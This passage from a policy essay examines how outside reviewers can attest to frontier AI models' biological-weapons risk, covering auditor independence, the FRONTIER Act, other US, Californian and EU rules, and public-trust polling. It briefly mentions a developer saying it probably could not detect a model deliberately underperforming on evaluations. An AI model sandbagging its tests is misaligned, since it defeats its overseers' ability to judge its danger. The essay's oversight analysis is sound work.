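The published reviews of biological risk seem to fit AAL-1. SecureBio tests one model at a time, in the versions the developer supplies. A reviewer at AAL-2 would also look at how the company runs its safeguards, and might have noticed the gap in Anthropic's biological filters. METR's staff at Anthropic and the assessors inside OpenAI have probably gone beyond what anyone was doing in January, and parts of their work look like AAL-2, but none of it covers biology.

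Since AAL-4 isn't feasible, every attestation now has to assume that the company didn't hide its worst results. Reviewers should state this assumption. They can rely on it less by choosing transcripts at random from a complete list instead of reading the ones the company picks, although the company would still have to supply an honest list.

### Taking the choice away from the developer

The most direct way to keep the hope of repeat work from influencing reviewers is to stop developers from choosing them. Developers would pay into a common fund, and a separate body would assign a reviewer to each model and pay the reviewer a fixed fee. A developer could then no longer punish a harsh report by withholding future work.

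Pollution control provides good evidence for this. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues found that these auditors reported 7% of plants as breaking the limit for airborne particles, when the true figure was 59%. For about half of the factories in their experiment, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution.

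The experiment tested these changes largely as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. It is also much easier to repeat a measurement of a chimney than a judgement about whether a model gave a virologist serious help. Random assignment needs enough reviewers to choose from. If only two organizations are qualified to review biological evidence, a developer will get the same one about half the time. A fund could avoid this by assigning individual biologists and AI testers to temporary teams, and *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests a similar arrangement, consortia.

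American finance has relied more on supervising the auditors. After the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to inspect and discipline the firms that audit listed companies. Listed companies still choose and pay their auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. This nonprofit would set standards, subject to government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The paper also recommends standard contract terms, so that developers can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and urgently exploring new ways to pay auditors.

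It may be simpler to have the government do the review. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that, with only about five leading developers, government assessment could be faster and more independent than a private assessment industry built from scratch. This argument is strong for biology because the government already employs people with the necessary clearances. But a government assessor would have the same problem as CAISI unless the law required it to publish its findings.

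### What the FRONTIER Act would change

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill, combines several of these remedies. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026, and it went to two House committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

The bill would require two kinds of outside review. A "large" developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI over three years, would have to hire an auditor every year to check whether it had followed its own safety framework. A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending, would also have to hire an "independent verification organization", a private body licensed by the government, to judge whether the framework and the company's precautions were adequate.

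The difference matters for biology because an annual auditor would have to pass a company that set its threshold in the wrong place and then kept to it, while the licensed verifier could object to the threshold itself. A company that significantly changed its framework, as Anthropic did when it replaced "significantly help" with "functionally substitute", would have to publish a justification within 30 days.

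#### Choosing and paying the verifier

The developer would choose and pay the reviewer in both cases. It couldn't make an auditor's pay depend on the results, and neither could have a financial interest in the other. The commerce department would write conflict-of-interest rules for verifiers, and an applicant would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry. Specialist subcontractors would have to meet the same conflict rules, so SecureBio's position would depend on details that nobody has written yet.

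None of this would stop verifiers from hoping for repeat work. The bill sets no minimum term for a verifier's contract and wouldn't prevent a developer from replacing a verifier after a bad report. To counter this, the bill would require the government to revoke a verifier's licence if a model the verifier had approved turned out to lack acceptable protection against catastrophe, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer didn't carry out. Verifiers would therefore have a reason to put their concerns in writing. But the threat of losing a licence may not outweigh a valuable contract, because biological catastrophes are rare and a lenient verifier would probably never face one.

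The government could also order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" a verifier's findings, much like the repeat measurements in Gujarat. This would be most useful if a different verifier did it, but the bill doesn't require that. Nor does the bill assign reviewers at random or pay them from a common fund. It would charge large developers fees to pay for a public register, and Congress could extend those fees to pay reviewers.

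Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed verification and takes no corporate donations. He expects a competitive market of verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes", according to Capitol Releases. But verifiers would compete for developers' business. And under the bill, victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Some protection makes sense, since no small biosecurity firm could insure itself against a pandemic. But with these limits on lawsuits, nearly all of the accountability would come from the licence, and so from the under secretary who controls it, a political appointee chosen by the commerce secretary.

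#### The question put to the verifier

The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk explicitly covers biological weapons. It includes a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident by giving help that is "not publicly available" with such a weapon. Information doesn't count if people could find it in much the same form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. The baseline is therefore what people could find without such models, so a developer couldn't defend itself by showing that a competitor's chatbot gives the same help.

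The bill's test of adequacy is more troubling. It treats protection as acceptable if it is enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A virologist can help estimate the risk, but has no special authority to decide how many medical discoveries would justify a given chance of an epidemic. Under the bill, a private body hired by the developer would make that judgement. The bill allows panels of experts on particular risks, but they would advise the government on licences, not on this trade-off. It would be better for the government to set the acceptable level of risk and for the verifier to report only whether the evidence met it.

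#### Access and redaction

Licensed verifiers would have a legal right of access to the unredacted records, staff and systems that their work reasonably required, and would have to describe any important limit on their access in their reports. This would be the largest improvement on current practice. A company could still restrict its annual auditor's note-taking or require the auditor to read sensitive files on the premises, which is reasonable for red-teaming transcripts.

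A developer would also find it hard to suppress a verifier's report, because the verifier would send it to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. Readers could compare the two, as they could with SecureBio's report on GPT-5.5 and OpenAI's summary of it.

The developer would make the redactions, for reasons that include public safety, national security and trade secrets. It would have to describe what kind of material it had removed and why. If a redaction seemed too broad, the attorney general and participating state attorneys general could ask the commerce department to review it, and the department could read the full report in private to decide. But nobody would have to disclose whether the redactions affected the conclusion, although SecureBio's own rules require this. Congress could add the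 same requirement without exposing any biological detail.

Verifiers would report at least every six months. In the six months after OpenAI published the GPT-5.5 system card, it released GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, so a regular report could easily miss a release. The bill partly deals with this by requiring a supplementary report within seven days if a verifier decides an earlier reassurance no longer holds. However, the publication rule covers only the regular reports, so the public might go on reading a reassurance that the verifier had already withdrawn.

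The bill would give the commerce department 180 days to write the licensing rules, and very large developers would then have a year from the first licence to hire a verifier. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, that duty might not begin until the middle of 2028.

NetChoice, a technology industry group, told the Washington Examiner that the "aggressive auditing regime" could put trade secrets at risk. Other critics want stricter oversight. In a joint letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation, Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and others urged the Senate to make audits mandatory and independent and to leave states free to add stricter rules (ARI, 2026). The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on developers over outside audits and the disclosure of catastrophic risks, so no state could require better verifiers if the federal ones proved too lenient.

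### Uninvited researchers and false statements

Licensing does not help a biologist whom no developer has hired. A researcher who gets dangerous advice from a public model may have broken the company's terms of use, and could lose their account or be sued for reporting it. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends safe harbours, which legally protect good-faith research and auditing if people follow established good practice. In biology, that practice should include reporting the finding privately first and not publishing the model's answer. Protected researchers would be the only reviewers who did not need anyone to grant them access, though they could test only released models.

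The FRONTIER Act's penalties for false statements would give companies some incentive to report accurately. A developer couldn't knowingly make an inaccurate statement or "convey a false impression" in the report that accompanies a new model. The ban on false impressions is valuable because vague reassurances are seldom false, even when they mislead. Each violation could cost up to $1 million a day. However, prosecutors would have to prove that the company knew, and statements that were reasonable and made in good faith would be exempt. A verifier that knowingly misled the public could lose its licence, but the bill sets no fine for doing so.

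The European Union's AI Act allows much larger penalties. The European Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving it incorrect or misleading information. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the maximum is $600 million, which equals 600 days of the maximum American fine for a single violation.

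### The rules in December 2026

The newest American commitment is a voluntary accord that President Trump and technology executives signed on 29 September, under which the companies would work with "independent auditors". *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 3 December the White House published deadlines it had agreed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Each company is to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety team by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum standards for technical controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

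Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force that set the deadlines. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding". The companies choose their own auditors, audits have no completion deadline, and none of the published commitments requires anyone to release the results.

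The accord may not cover biology. According to The Straits Times, the auditors are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. That wording more clearly covers a model that hacks into a computer without permission than one that accurately answers a weapons maker's questions. OpenAI and Anthropic could perhaps meet the deadline by naming organizations that already work inside the companies, none of which is reviewing biological evidence.

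In a proposal separate from the FRONTIER Act, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal called for the Department of Energy to test the most powerful models before release, with no right for developers to refuse, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The department is well suited to biological testing because it runs the national laboratories. The proposal would also end developers' control over who tests their models.

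Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. The Next Web reported that under this draft, evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend a model, and the developer could challenge the decision only afterwards. Without licensing, Anthropic's draft would lack the main check on a reviewer whom the developer chooses. Some check on reviewers seems worthwhile, even though licensing can keep out good newcomers, because so much depends on evidence the public can't see.

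California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has been in force since January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new model, summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. The law covers expert-level help with biological weapons and punishes materially false statements about catastrophic risk. It doesn't require an outside audit, so a developer can comply by disclosing that no outsider took part.

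In the European Union, developers can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter must always assess certain risks, including biological weapons. They also agree to have qualified outside evaluators test their most capable models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they look for evaluators and find none. The second exception could matter in biology, which has so few evaluators. Signatories give the fullest account of their assessments to the Commission's AI Office and publish a summary only where one is needed to assess or reduce the risk. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, a power that no American agency has.

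| Measure | Status | Who picks the reviewer | Is biology covered? | What the developer must publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary | The company | Not explicitly | Nothing specified |
| FRONTIER Act, annual audit | Bill | The developer | Yes | Summary and redacted report |
| FRONTIER Act, verification | Bill | The developer, from licensed bodies | Yes | Summary and redacted report |
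| California's law | In force | The developer, if it wants one | Yes | Framework, risk summaries and the role of outsiders |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, alongside a binding law | The developer; the Commission can also appoint experts | Yes | A summary, where needed |

The developer can choose the reviewer in every row. Only the European Commission can add a reviewer whom the company didn't select, and it has no duty to tell the public what that reviewer finds.

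## Whom the public believes

Most people will never be able to check an attestation about AI and biological weapons, so its value to them depends on whether they believe the reviewer. Pollsters have asked Americans how much they trust scientists, the military, government agencies and AI companies, and who should test AI models. These surveys are only a rough guide, because the pollsters didn't ask about reviewers of withheld evidence.

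### Scientists, soldiers, agencies and companies

In October 2025, 77% of American adults had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence that scientists would "act in the best interests of the public", according to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 182* (2026). The figure was 76% for the military, 47% for journalists, 36% for business leaders and 28% for elected officials. Pew surveyed 5,111 adults, about half of whom were asked about scientists.

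In April 2020, early in the pandemic, 87% of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists. The share with a great deal of confidence has since fallen from 39% to 28%, while the share with a fair amount has stayed at about half.

According to Pew Research Center's *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?*, 90% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists. The Republican figure fell by 22 points between April 2020 and December 2021 and has hardly changed since. Both parties have less faith in scientists as decision-makers. In Pew's 2024 survey, 58% of Democrats and 26% of Republicans thought scientists were better than other people at making decisions on science policy, according to APS News' *Science Policy News from AIP* (2024). More people would therefore probably believe a panel of scientists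 about what a model can do than about whether a company should release it.

Two other surveys cover groups that resemble the remaining kinds of reviewer. In *June Wave 1* (2026), Gallup asked 1,001 adults by telephone to rate their confidence in American institutions. In January 2026, KFF, a health policy research organization, asked about trust in the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) for information on vaccines (KFF, 2026).

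| Group and latest survey | Around 2020 | Latest | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists (Pew Research Center, October 2025) | 87% | 77% | 90% | 65% |
| The military (Gallup, June 2026) | 72% | 61% | 42% | 88% |
| Higher education (Gallup, June 2026) | 48% (2018) | 38% | 50% | 23% |
| The CDC (KFF, January 2026) | 85% | 47% | 55% | 43% |
| Large technology companies (Gallup, June 2026) | 32% | 20% | 13% | 29% |

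The pollsters used different scales, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. Gallup counts only "a great deal" and "quite a lot" of confidence, which is a stricter standard than Pew's "fair amount". KFF's 2020 question was about the coronavirus rather than vaccines in general. But the differences between the parties are too large to result from the scales. Democrats would probably believe a university virologist more readily than a general, while Republicans would probably believe the general more readily.

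The decline in public trust in the CDC should worry anyone who wants CAISI to be the main public voice on AI and biology. In 2020, 90% of Republicans trusted the CDC. Republicans' trust fell first, and then Democrats' trust fell from 64% to 55% between September 2025 and January 2026, as KFF reported. PBS's *Only half of U.S. adults trust the CDC's public health recommendations* described a different poll, in which trust stayed between 74% and 78% from 2022 to 2025, then dropped to about 50% in 2026. In the same poll, 70% trusted local health agencies, according to de Beaumont Foundation's *Trust in CDC Falls* (2026).

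People distinguish between an agency's staff and its leaders. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Americans More Confident in Career Scientists at U.S. Health Agencies Than Leaders* (2026) surveyed 1,650 adults in February. About two-thirds were confident that career scientists gave trustworthy information on public health, but only about four in ten said this of the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. More people might believe CAISI's findings if its biologists signed them than if the commerce secretary announced them.

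Opinions of federal agencies also change with the president. Pew Research Center found that 51% of Republicans had a favourable view of the Justice Department in August 2025, up 18 points from a year earlier, while Democrats' views had worsened. The overall rating had barely moved. After an election, a government institute could gain the trust of one party's supporters and lose that of the other's, even if its tests stayed the same.

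The military's good reputation doesn't extend to the agencies that overseers with security clearances would work with. YouGov's *Trust in Government Agencies* (2026), a February survey of 1,063 adult citizens, found that 35% considered the Defense Department trustworthy and 33% untrustworthy. Opinion on the National Security Agency was evenly split, at 29% each. The CIA did worse, with 26% considering it trustworthy and 36% untrustworthy. People can still want an agency to exist without believing what it says. *Public Attitudes on U.S. Intelligence (2023-2024)*, by Busby, Nguyen and Slick (2026), reported that most Americans think the intelligence agencies are vital.

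Trust in AI companies is low almost everywhere. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 24% of Americans had at least some trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 74% had little or none.

### Britain and the rest of Europe

British people trust scientists about as much as Americans do. Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, surveyed nearly 72,000 people in 2022 and 2023. On a scale from 1 to 5, average trust was 3.82 in Britain, 3.86 in the United States and 3.62 overall. Germany's annual *Wissenschaftsbarometer* shows a fall since 2020 similar to the American one. The share of Germans who trusted science and research fell from 73% in April 2020 to 55% in 2024. But it was only 46% in 2019, so any comparison that starts early in the pandemic starts from an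 unusually high level.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that Southeast Asians are the most likely to trust their own governments to regulate AI, while Europeans and North Americans are more sceptical. In a British survey of about 3,500 people for the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute in late 2024, more than three-quarters thought it important that government or independent regulators, rather than private companies alone, oversee AI safety.

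### Who should test the models

When pollsters offer "independent experts" as an answer, more people usually choose it than any other. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports a 2025 Gallup survey that let people choose more than one answer. In it, 72% of Americans wanted independent experts to run safety tests, 48% wanted the government to and 37% wanted each company to. In a survey of 51,993 Americans that Anthropic (2026) commissioned in late 2025, 43% trusted independent experts to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. Only 20% trusted the federal government and 15% trusted AI companies, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey.

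Neither question specified who would choose or pay the experts. SecureBio, CAISI and a university virologist could all claim to be independent of the developer in some sense, and respondents could imagine whichever they preferred.

Answers change when a survey doesn't offer an independent expert as an option. In June 2026, during a dispute between Anthropic and the US government over a new model, Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) asked 1,690 adults whom they trusted more "to determine whether the model is safe". Thirty percent chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, and 56% said they didn't know enough to have an opinion. In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) asked 2,000 adults whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" advanced AI. The most common single answer was "none of the above", but more than half of those who chose one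 of the other options preferred a multinational or public-private partnership.

Support for testing itself is broad. The closest poll question to this subject is in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), and was put to 1,007 likely voters in June 2026. It described federal tests of whether models could help with "cyberattacks, bioweapons, nuclear attacks, or other dangerous uses", and gave one argument for them and one against. The tests were supported by 59% and opposed by 23%, with higher support among Republicans (65%) than Democrats (56%). Establishing CAISI by law had 64% support, with almost no gap between the parties.

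The AI Policy Institute favours regulation, and it used online panels that people choose to join. Its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), shows that support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% depending on the question. Support was lowest on the question about national security tests, which is the most relevant one here.

Verasight also found that 87% of people were at least somewhat concerned about AI helping to develop biological or chemical weapons. Some 89% wanted companies to publish their safety test results, and the same share wanted independent evaluators to review the most powerful systems before release. But the question about publishing didn't mention that some results could help an attacker, so the answers don't show that people would object to withholding those results.

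None of these pollsters asked whom people would believe about a model's biological abilities, or whether they would accept a finding based on evidence they couldn't see. A pollster could easily test both by showing people the same short attestation with different signatories, which would be more useful than another question about trust in general.

### Experiments on messengers

Psychologists have run experiments of this kind on other subjects for decades. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave students identical articles under different names. One article, about atomic submarines, was attributed to either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Opinions moved towards the article's position by a net 23% when the source was credible and about 7% when it wasn't. Four weeks later the gap had disappeared,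 apparently because people remembered the claim better than its source. Later experiments found that the gap faded only under some conditions, so a reviewer can't assume that people who doubt its findings at first will accept them later.

Credibility includes expertise and honesty, and honesty seems to matter more when someone is correcting a false belief. In *Can you believe it?*, Ecker and Antonio (2021) had people read a report containing a false claim and then a retraction, and tested whether they still relied on the claim. Retractions from untrustworthy sources had no effect, while the source's expertise made little difference. The experiments were designed to check an earlier result by Guillory and Geraci and confirmed it, which makes this one of the better-supported findings. This suggests that a reviewer of AI models may persuade people more by proving independence than by listing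 more qualifications.

#### Motive and money

Specialists also consider a speaker's motives when deciding what to believe. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) showed 269 American doctors summaries of invented drug trials that varied in quality and source of funding. The odds that a doctor would be willing to prescribe the drug were about half as high when a drug company had funded the trial as when the National Institutes of Health had. Industry funding counted against high-quality trials as well as low-quality ones.

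A test in real working conditions gave a different result. John and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review*, randomly varied whether a medical journal's reviewers saw authors' conflict-of-interest disclosures. Across nearly 1,500 manuscripts, the disclosures did not significantly change the reviewers' scores. Specialists may react strongly to funding when they read a short summary, but much less when they have a whole paper to judge. If so, a hired evaluator has another reason to publish its methods in detail.

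#### Shared identity

People listen more to their own side. *Elite party cues increase vaccination intentions among Republicans* (Pink et al., 2021) studied 1,480 unvaccinated Republicans. Intentions to get vaccinated were 7% higher among those who saw Republican politicians endorse COVID-19 vaccines than among those who saw Democrats do so, and nearly 6% higher than in a neutral control group. The effect was useful but not large, and the study measured intentions rather than vaccinations.

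Naming a politician can also have little effect. Verasight told half of its sample that a bill on AI companies' stock was Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal and told the other half that it was "a Senator's". Support was 64% with Sanders's name and 69% without it. I calculate that this difference has a margin of error of about five points, after allowing for the survey's weighting, so the name may have had no effect.

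Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2011) found a much larger effect in *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*. They described fictional scientists with impressive qualifications to 1,500 Americans and asked whether each was a trustworthy expert. When a scientist described climate change as an established risk, people with individualistic values were over 70 percentage points less likely than egalitarians to consider the scientist a trustworthy expert. When the same scientist called the evidence unsettled, egalitarians were over 50 points less likely than individualists to do so. People were partly judging the expert by the conclusion. These figures come from one experiment and compare people with strongly contrasting values, so most people would differ by less.

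#### Statements against interest

A claim is more convincing when the speaker would have preferred to say the opposite. In *Rumors and Health Care Reform*, Berinsky (2017) tested corrections of the false rumour that the 2010 US health law created "death panels" to decide who deserved care. Corrections from a Republican, whose party had gained from the rumour, worked better than those from a Democrat or a nonpartisan source, and could persuade people of either party. In *Correcting misinformation about climate change*, Benegal and Scruggs (2018) found much the same for false claims about climate change. However, both studies covered subjects on which the parties' positions were well known, which made the speaker's interest obvious.

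### What this means for each kind of reviewer

**Developers** have the least credibility when they reassure people, because a reassurance helps them sell the model. Their admissions should be more convincing. OpenAI had nothing obvious to gain from writing that it probably couldn't catch GPT-6 Astra deliberately underperforming, so readers have more reason to believe this admission than OpenAI's verdict that the model is below the Critical threshold. But people may suspect a hidden motive even in a warning. In Verasight's survey, 43% of respondents thought AI companies' proposals for regulation mainly benefited the companies, and only 9% thought the proposals mainly protected the public.

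**Hired evaluators** benefit from the popularity of "independent experts" until readers learn who pays them. The experiment with doctors suggests that learning this could considerably reduce readers' trust, even when the evaluators' work is sound. Evaluators should disclose their funding anyway, because readers who discover it later will reasonably wonder what else is missing. The best way for an evaluator to counter this distrust is to have a record of unwelcome findings, such as SecureBio's report that GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 66% of high-risk prompts.

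**Government institutes** will be more convincing when their findings go against what the administration wants. An administration that wants American companies to move fast has little reason to exaggerate the danger of their models, so even its critics would take a warning from CAISI seriously. A reassurance would be less convincing, particularly to Democrats while a Republican is president. UK AISI is outside American party politics, but Americans have little reason to have heard of it.

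**Academies** probably start with the broadest trust, since about two-thirds of Republicans still have at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists. Academies could lose some of that trust by going beyond the evidence into policy. Writing their comments beside the government's claims, as the anthrax committee did, would help them keep evidence and policy separate.

Cleared overseers can't show the public the evidence that would prove their honesty, so their credibility depends heavily on disagreeing publicly with the agencies they work alongside. Anderson's report on bulk powers mentioned shortcomings in GCHQ's hacking, and PCLOB rejected the agencies' claims about telephone records. Readers of either could tell that the reviewer wasn't just repeating what officials wanted to hear.

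### Panels with sceptics or members from both parties

If people believe their own side and are impressed by statements against interest, a panel that includes both sides looks like an obvious solution. Such a panel could be balanced by party or by opinion about the risk.

Party balance would address partisan division, which has only partly developed over AI. Most of the gaps between parties in the AI Policy Institute's survey are small. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that few Americans think either party is better at handling AI, so a party's nominee might not bring much trust from that party's voters. Having each party name members could even lead people to see biological risk as a partisan issue. Party balance is easier to justify as a precaution, because University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that trust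 in scientists to look after the public's interests is polarized, even though AI itself isn't.

A party-balance rule also works only while the members keep their jobs. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) had such a rule, but after dismissals in 2025 its only remaining member was a Republican.

Balancing the reviewers by opinion seems more promising. For AI and biology, that would mean appointing at least one scientist who has publicly doubted that chatbots add much to the danger and one who has publicly warned that they do. Readers would learn the most from the signature of whoever had to change their mind, or at least resist their inclination, to sign.

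Here is an invented example, using the same starting point as before, a 10% chance that a model gives material uplift. Suppose the sceptic would sign a reassurance for 95% of harmless models and 60% of dangerous ones. The sceptic's signature lowers the chance to 6.6%, as the vague reassurance did. The worried scientist is harder to satisfy, and would sign for only 50% of harmless models and 5% of dangerous ones. Out of 1,000 models, that is 450 harmless and 5 dangerous, and the chance becomes

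5 / (5 + 450) ≈ 1.1%.

A reassurance from the worried scientist is therefore much more informative than one from the sceptic, while the reverse is true of a warning. A developer that could choose the panel would have every reason to fill it with sceptics, because their reassurances are easy to get, even though readers learn little from them.

Climate science provides a real test. Richard Muller, a physicist who had publicly criticized climate research, led Berkeley Earth, a new study of the temperature record partly funded by a foundation run by Charles Koch, an oil billionaire. In early 2011 Anthony Watts, who ran a popular sceptical blog, promised to accept whatever the team found. That October the team confirmed that the land had warmed, and Watts rejected the result despite his promise, objecting to the study's methods. Muller's change of mind got a great deal of attention and may well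 have persuaded people with no firm opinion.

Kahan and colleagues' experiment suggests why. When a known sceptic reaches a conclusion that committed sceptics reject, they can decide that this person was never a real expert, or never really one of them. A panel can make that harder by publishing its members' names and previous statements before it sees any evidence. Critics would then have to object to the members before knowing the verdict.

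A panel with opposing views would also need to be free to publish disagreements. If its findings had to be unanimous, one member could block them all or force the others into vague wording. The flu board's split vote was more informative than a compromise would have been. Each member should also know the subject, because a sceptic with no knowledge of virology could reassure other sceptics but wouldn't improve the review.

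Nobody seems to have tested experimentally whether such a panel makes people more willing to accept findings about AI. The idea that it does is a reasonable guess based on studies of single speakers.

### Being believed and being right

Surveys measure only how much the public trusts a reviewer. Whether the reviewer deserves that trust depends on their competence, honesty and access to the evidence. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued that the aim should be to place trust in people who are reliable, not to increase trust in general.

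The best example is from February 2003, when Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, relied on secret evidence to tell the United Nations that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological agents. Polls at the time showed that Americans trusted Powell far more than President Bush on Iraq. In March, Hans Blix, who led the UN's weapons inspectors, reported that they had found no evidence of mobile biological production, but he had less influence over American opinion. Powell's claim relied heavily on an informant known as Curveball, who later admitted having lied, and investigators found no such laboratories after the invasion.

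Powell was widely trusted and appears to have believed the claim, but he had not seen how weak the evidence was. A reviewer who had read only an AI developer's summaries would be in a similar position. People who choose reviewers should therefore look first at access to the evidence and competence, and use public trust only to choose between candidates who have both.

Public trust still matters. If a reliable reviewer warns that a model is dangerous and half the country dismisses the warning as politics, a government may find it hard to act. Reviewers can earn some trust by making their reliability easier to check, for example by stating how long they worked and what access they had, and by publishing their sealed reports later.

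### Readers who can act on an attestation

Few people will read an attestation. More than half of Verasight's respondents had no opinion about whom to trust on a model that the government and its developer were openly fighting over. Most people who learn of a finding will hear about it from a news report or a politician they like.

The most important readers are probably the legislators, journalists and scientists who pass on the reviewers' conclusion or act on it. Legislators decide whether to give CAISI its own law and whether to give reviewers a right of access to withheld evidence. They need a plain conclusion and a clear account of what the reviewers couldn't see, and some of them can ask for a confidential briefing.

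Journalists write the version of the statement that reaches the public. Fewer than half of Americans have confidence in them, but Eddy (2026), in *Majorities in Both Parties Say Media Criticism Keeps Politicians in Check*, found that 80% think criticism from news organizations keeps political leaders in line. A hurried reporter could overstate a finding, as the Center for AI Policy did when it took a modest result about Claude 3.5 Sonnet as evidence of a dangerous capability. A reviewer should therefore put the main limitation next to the main finding rather than at the end.

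Scientists can judge whether the tests made sense, and the public hears from them when they object. But scientists can judge the tests only if the attestation gives details such as the hours spent, the model versions tested and the reasons for any dissent.
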